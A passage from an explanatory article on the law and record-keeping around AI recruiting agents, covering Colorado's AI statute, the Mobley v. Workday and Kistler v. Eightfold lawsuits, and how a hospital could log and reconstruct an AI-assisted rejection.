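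The vendor, which Colorado calls the developer, must give the employer a description of the system's intended uses, the categories of data used in training, its known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review. It must also tell the employer about updates that are likely to affect the output materially. If the vendor replaced the agent's model and a score of 65 came to mean something different, the vendor should tell the hospital. The statute doesn't require the hospital to tell its recruiter.

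Many recruiting agents run on another company's language model, which makes problems harder to trace. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the agent's maker to obtain the model company's documentation and make it available to the employer. It also called for instructions, where appropriate, on finding the main factors behind a specific output. The state has since revised the draft.

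The statute applies when the system "materially influences" a decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November. They presume that the system influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score or recommendation that the employer looked at before or while deciding. In one example, the presumption applies even though the hiring manager reviews work samples and interviews every candidate as well as seeing their AI scores. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review.

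To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had enough time to do so
- had the necessary authority and expertise

The employer can also cite a decision that went against the AI as evidence. This could encourage bad practice, because a recruiter can produce such evidence by occasionally overriding the agent, even when it is right. Hiding the score from the recruiter probably wouldn't exempt the employer from the rules, because the statute also covers outputs that constrain or rank, and the agent still chooses which 20 CVs she reads.

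When the system influences a rejection, the employer must tell the candidate within 30 days what role the system played. Candidates can then ask to correct inaccurate data, but not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. According to Staney, the employer has 45 days to complete the review, and AI may not assist in it. If 5% of the hospital's 980 rejected applicants asked for a review, its staff would have 49 to do without AI.

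The definition of meaningful human review comes closer than anything else in these laws to describing what a recruiter should see. The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind the output. To review the analyst in 12th place, a recruiter would need the CV, the weights and some account of how the agent reached the analyst's score.

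However, this standard applies to the person who reviews a rejection after a candidate complains. The recruiter who made the original choice could have worked from only a list of names and scores. The hospital would then have to gather information for the reviewer that might have prevented the mistake. Giving the recruiter that information in the first place would be more sensible, and would also help the hospital rebut the presumption.

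The law may not cover sourcing, because it excludes "search" from the decisions it regulates and doesn't define the word. The exclusion may be meant for ordinary search engines, but a vendor could argue that it also covers an agent looking for analysts on a professional network.

As of early December 2026, it is also unclear when enforcement of the law will begin. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 version in April, in a case brought by the AI company xAI. Staney writes that the hold also affects the new law and will last until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that the adopted rules are not yet final. The Attorney General has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In the US Chamber of Commerce's comments on the draft rules, Crenshaw (2026) argues that such a statement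 doesn't bind future enforcement and asks for at least a year to comply.

### Federal retreat on unintentional discrimination

US federal law has no general requirement to tell recruiters or candidates about AI in hiring, though plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that the rules on consumer reports apply to its scores. The main federal protection is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin. It also prohibits disparate impact, where a neutral rule excludes more of one group and the employer can't justify it as job-related. The hospital's rule against career breaks could count as disparate impact if it removes more women.

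In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, in an order that singled out Colorado's earlier law for criticism.

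An executive order can't repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue over disparate impact, and states can enforce their own laws. But federal investigators are now less likely to ask the hospital for each filter's pass rate, so it has one less outside reason to ask its vendor for those figures.

### Who must be told what

The last column of the table shows what each law requires for the recruiter. "Indirect" means that the employer avoids some duties if the recruiter is informed and involved enough.

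| Law | Who informs whom | What | When | The recruiter's own information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Vendor informs employer | Accuracy, limits, how to interpret and oversee the system | From 2 December 2027, with the product | Enough to interpret and override outputs; no set content |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Employer informs candidate | Use of the system; its role in a decision, on request | From 2 December 2027 | Training and support for whoever oversees the system |
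| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Employer informs candidate | Solely automated decisions and the logic behind them | Now, when collecting data and on request | Indirect |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Employer informs candidate | Automated decisions and how to contest them | Since 5 February 2026 | Indirect |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer informs candidates and the public | Use of the tool, what it assesses, summary of the bias audit | Now, ten business days before use | None |
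| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer gives notice to the people affected | Use of AI in hiring | Since 1 January 2026 | None |
| California privacy rules | Employer informs candidate | Purpose, how the system works, access and opt-out rights | From 1 January 2027, before use | Indirect |
| Colorado, developer duties | Vendor informs employer | Uses, limits, instructions, material updates | From 1 January 2027; enforcement reportedly on hold | None directly |
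| Colorado, employer duties | Employer informs candidate | Use of the system, then its role in a rejection | Before use, and within 30 days of the rejection | Main factors and limits, but only for someone reviewing a contested rejection |

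## Who answers for an AI-assisted rejection, and what records are needed?

When an AI recruiting agent wrongly screens someone out, the employer is the obvious party to blame because discrimination law covers its hiring decisions. But the employer may not know how the software ranks people, and the vendor can argue that it never rejected anyone. Two American lawsuits are testing whether the vendor is also legally responsible to applicants.

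### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

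In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (July 2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that, as a software vendor, it isn't covered by the discrimination laws. The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company can be an agent if employers hand over one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview, whether the company uses software or a person reading résumés.

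At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So if the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable.

The agency theory doesn't cover software that only applies criteria the employer chose. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants by age. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally. Only the disparate-impact claims survived, so Mobley doesn't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate.

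In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant fits this description if:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
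- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically

Workday objected that its software doesn't recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin replied that a "low" result from Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool could count as a denied recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" also counts. So whether a candidate can join a lawsuit could depend on a label that a vendor chose for a recruiter's screen.

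At this stage, Lin asked only whether the allegations were plausible, so her order isn't a finding that the tools discriminate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she ruled in July 2025 that the collective also includes people assessed by HiredScore's AI features, although Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product it had acquired later.

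Two rulings in 2026 settled some of the legal questions. In March, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She dismissed the California-law claims and the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, but let the plaintiffs add facts and refile.

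They did, and in June she allowed both sets of claims to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that Workday's customers are liable. In the revised disability claim, they allege that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. The hospital's rule against career breaks could have a similar effect without any inference about illness.

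### Workday's defence

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse their request and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that the customer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject.

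Workday also argues that for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison doesn't reveal much, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have usually been rejected many times. Comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced at both groups of employers would be more useful, but the plaintiffs may not be able to do this. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

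Existing data could settle part of the dispute. In 2025, Workday told the court that it can see which customers have enabled its AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* relies on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether that law covers AI scoring tools. Besides credit reports, the law covers the background reports that companies sell to employers. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before ordering such a report and give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute errors with the company that compiled the report, which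 must then investigate.

The dispute depends largely on what a vendor like Eightfold does. The vendor resembles a background-check company if it gathers or evaluates information about people in order to report on them to employers, but less so if it only supplies software that employers use on their own applicants' files. A score produced by comparing a CV with a job description looks like the output of a software tool. The argument for treating the score as a report is stronger when the vendor adds outside information, such as a candidate's LinkedIn history.

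A win for the plaintiffs could help applicants who can't prove discrimination. If the software wrongly recorded that an applicant lacked SQL skills, the applicant could see the error and correct it before the rejection became final. It's less clear how an applicant would dispute a score of 2.5 out of 5 if all the facts behind it were accurate. The question was still open when Mills wrote in October 2026.

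### How responsibility spreads

Even if courts hold vendors liable, someone still has to work out what went wrong. A recruiting agent may combine one company's language model with another company's software and an employer's own settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research and regulations on such arrangements. Applied to a recruiting agent, their analysis looks roughly like this:

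| Who | What they control | What they often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The language model and its updates | Which jobs and applicants it assesses |
| Software vendor | Instructions to the model, scoring, screens, default settings | How each employer uses the results |
| Employer | Criteria, filters, cut-offs, recruiters' time | How the model and the scoring work |
| Recruiter | The choice among candidates on the screen | The people the agent left out |

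Sharma and Molamohammadi use a fictional case to illustrate the problem. An employer licenses a screening platform, and eighteen months later the vendor buys the company that made the platform's matching model. The version in use is no longer the one described in the fairness documents. The employer has set its cut-offs on the vendor's advice. A recruiter then notices that the system is disproportionately filtering out some groups.

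The vendor blames the employer's cut-offs, and the employer blames the model. Neither can see the design choices the model's makers made before the takeover. All three have met their own legal obligations, and no contract requires them to cooperate, even though a fix might need changes from each of them.

Sharma and Molamohammadi consider this problem structural and argue that nobody could see the whole system even if everyone cooperated. But some of the uncertainty in their example comes from poor record-keeping. If the employer had logged the model version and cut-off behind each result, it could compare results before and after the change. Suppose women's pass rate fell from 75% to 60% when the new version arrived, while men's stayed at 77%. If the cut-offs and the mix of applicants hadn't changed, the new version would be the likely cause. The employer would still need the vendor's help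 to find out what had changed in the model.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that contracts specify who must correct a problem, how quickly, and at whose expense. Such a contract would help the hospital recover its costs from the vendor, but a rejected applicant could still sue the hospital.

### When the recruiter gets the blame

The hospital's only evidence of human involvement might be a line such as "Shortlist approved by recruiter, 20 November, 10:14". The vendor can cite this as proof that a person made the decision, and the hospital can use it to blame the recruiter instead of its own choice of software.

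A recruiter's responsibility for the rejections depends on what she saw when she approved the shortlist. If the screen displayed only 20 names and an "Approve" button, she had no way to know that the agent had removed 160 people for not mentioning SQL, and it would be unfair to blame her for those rejections. If the screen showed the number removed, the rule and links to the CVs, and she had an hour to look at them, she would bear some responsibility for approving the list without checking. A log entry that recorded only her approval would be the same in both cases.

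The recruiter probably wouldn't have to defend a federal lawsuit over race or age discrimination herself. As Lin noted in her 2024 ruling, the appeals court for the western states has held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under the main federal laws against such discrimination. The appeals court reasoned in part that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its staff. But the recruiter could still lose her job over a mistake she had no way to detect.

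A fairer rule would hold the recruiter responsible only for what she could see, had time to check and had the authority to change. Sharma and Molamohammadi want employers to train recruiters in how the software filters people, when to override it, and their legal responsibility for discriminatory results. Teaching the recruiter about that responsibility without showing her what the filters removed would make her easier to blame without helping her prevent mistakes.

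### One rejection, reconstructed

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the details needed to reconstruct a decision: the software version, the settings and cut-offs, the vendor's updates, any manual changes, and which tools assessed each application at which stage. These logs would document most of what the system did. To judge the recruiter's part fairly, the hospital also needs a record of what her screen displayed and what she opened.

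Take Tomas, one of the ten analysts whom the SQL filter wrongly removed. His CV describes weekly reports that he built in Snowflake, a database product that people query with SQL. He asks the hospital why it rejected him, and the hospital finds this record (the details are invented):

| Part of the record | Entry for Tomas |
|---|---|
| Brief and criteria | Brief, version 2: "strong SQL skills". Recorded as required; recruiter approved on 4 November |
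| Software | Agent version 5.1, the language model's version number, and the filter's search terms: "SQL", "structured query language" |
| Inputs | CV and application form as submitted, and the text the agent extracted from them |
| Filters | Right to work, location and career break: passed. SQL: failed, "no mention found" |
| Scores | None, because the filter removed him before the ranking |
| Displayed | "SQL rule: 160 removed", with a link to their CVs |
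| Opened | The filter log and a random sample of 30 rejected CVs, not including his |
| Changes and reasons | None. Recruiter released the rejection messages on 20 November |

The hospital can now tell Tomas that the filter didn't recognise the product he named and that nobody read his CV. It can also see that the recruiter checked a sample and was unlucky. The vendor should correct the search terms, and the hospital should reassess everyone the SQL rule removed, including the other nine analysts.

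The hospital can find out whether the error kept Tomas off the shortlist by adding "Snowflake" to the search terms and rerunning the ranking several times. If he consistently comes about ninth, he should have been on the shortlist. He would have missed it anyway if he comes about 300th, though the filter was still wrong. The rerun needs the other applicants' CVs as well as his, because a rank depends on who else applied. It also needs the same model, and vendors may not keep old versions, so the hospital should save the original results rather than rely on reproducing them.

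The entry on the SQL filter could also matter in court. The hospital chose the criterion, so the filter looks a little like Lin's spreadsheet. But the agent read the CV and concluded that Tomas didn't meet the criterion, which looks more like screening by the vendor's AI. Lin's rulings don't settle a case that mixes the two, and without a log the two sides would have to argue about who did what before they reached the legal question.

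The software should create these entries as events happen, because an explanation the agent writes afterwards may not be faithful to what happened. The recruiter shouldn't have to type a reason for each of the 980 rejections, because she would soon paste in the same phrase every time. She should have to give a short reason when she changes a criterion, overrides the agent or restores a candidate.

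### Could the records be used against the hospital?

A cautious lawyer might advise the hospital not to keep all this, because Tomas's record clearly documents the hospital's mistake and the other nine analysts could use it too. Workday's argument about the lack of evidence that its AI scored people suggests that missing records can help a defendant.

A lack of records doesn't prevent a lawsuit. Mobley v. Workday survived a motion to dismiss partly because of the number of rejections Mobley received and the hours at which they arrived. Once a case is under way, an employer without records will struggle to show that a person considered the applicant or that a filter was relevant to the job. Some employers must keep the data by law, for example under California's civil rights rules. An employer that deletes records once it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the court, so it should set a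 deletion schedule in advance and suspend it if someone complains.

Bussing accepts that an employer that looks for problems may find them, but thinks this is better than discovering them in a lawsuit. That is good advice for an employer that intends to fix what it finds. But an employer that expects few complaints may be better off not knowing, so applicants probably can't rely on these records unless the law requires them.

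### Limits on access and retention

The records also hold personal data on 1,000 people, most of whom will never work at the hospital. It can reduce the risk by storing each CV once and linking to it, and by restricting who can see what:

| Records | Who can open them | When to delete them |
|---|---|---|
| CVs, verdicts and scores | Recruiters while the vacancy is open, then only people handling a complaint or an audit | When the deadline for claims has passed, or later if the law requires |
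| What the recruiter opened and changed | The recruiter, and people handling a complaint or an audit | At the same time as the CVs |
| Answers about gender, age and disability | An analyst who has no part in choosing candidates | At the same time as the CVs |
| Criteria, software versions and group totals | Hospital managers and, where needed, the vendor | After several years, because they are useful for comparing vacancies |

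If Tomas asks for his record, he should get the entries about him and the rule that excluded him, but not the other applicants' CVs. Deleting CVs means nobody can rerun the ranking. Collecting too little data also causes problems. The expert in Mobley's age discrimination case reportedly had no ages to analyse.

Recruiters have reason to worry about the log of what they opened. A manager could use it to time how long they spend on each CV, or to question everyone who overrides the agent more often than average. To reconstruct a rejection, the hospital needs to know which information was on the screen, which files the recruiter opened, and what she changed. It doesn't need keystrokes, screen recordings or exact reading times. The recruiter should be able to read her own log and add a note, such as "40 vacancies open this week".

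The log can protect the recruiter by proving that the screen never displayed the SQL rule, but it can also count against her if she ignored a clear warning. She may accept that if the hospital uses individual logs only for complaints and audits, not performance reviews. If managers use the logs to rate recruiters, some will open CVs without reading them, and the logs will no longer show whether anyone considered the applicant.
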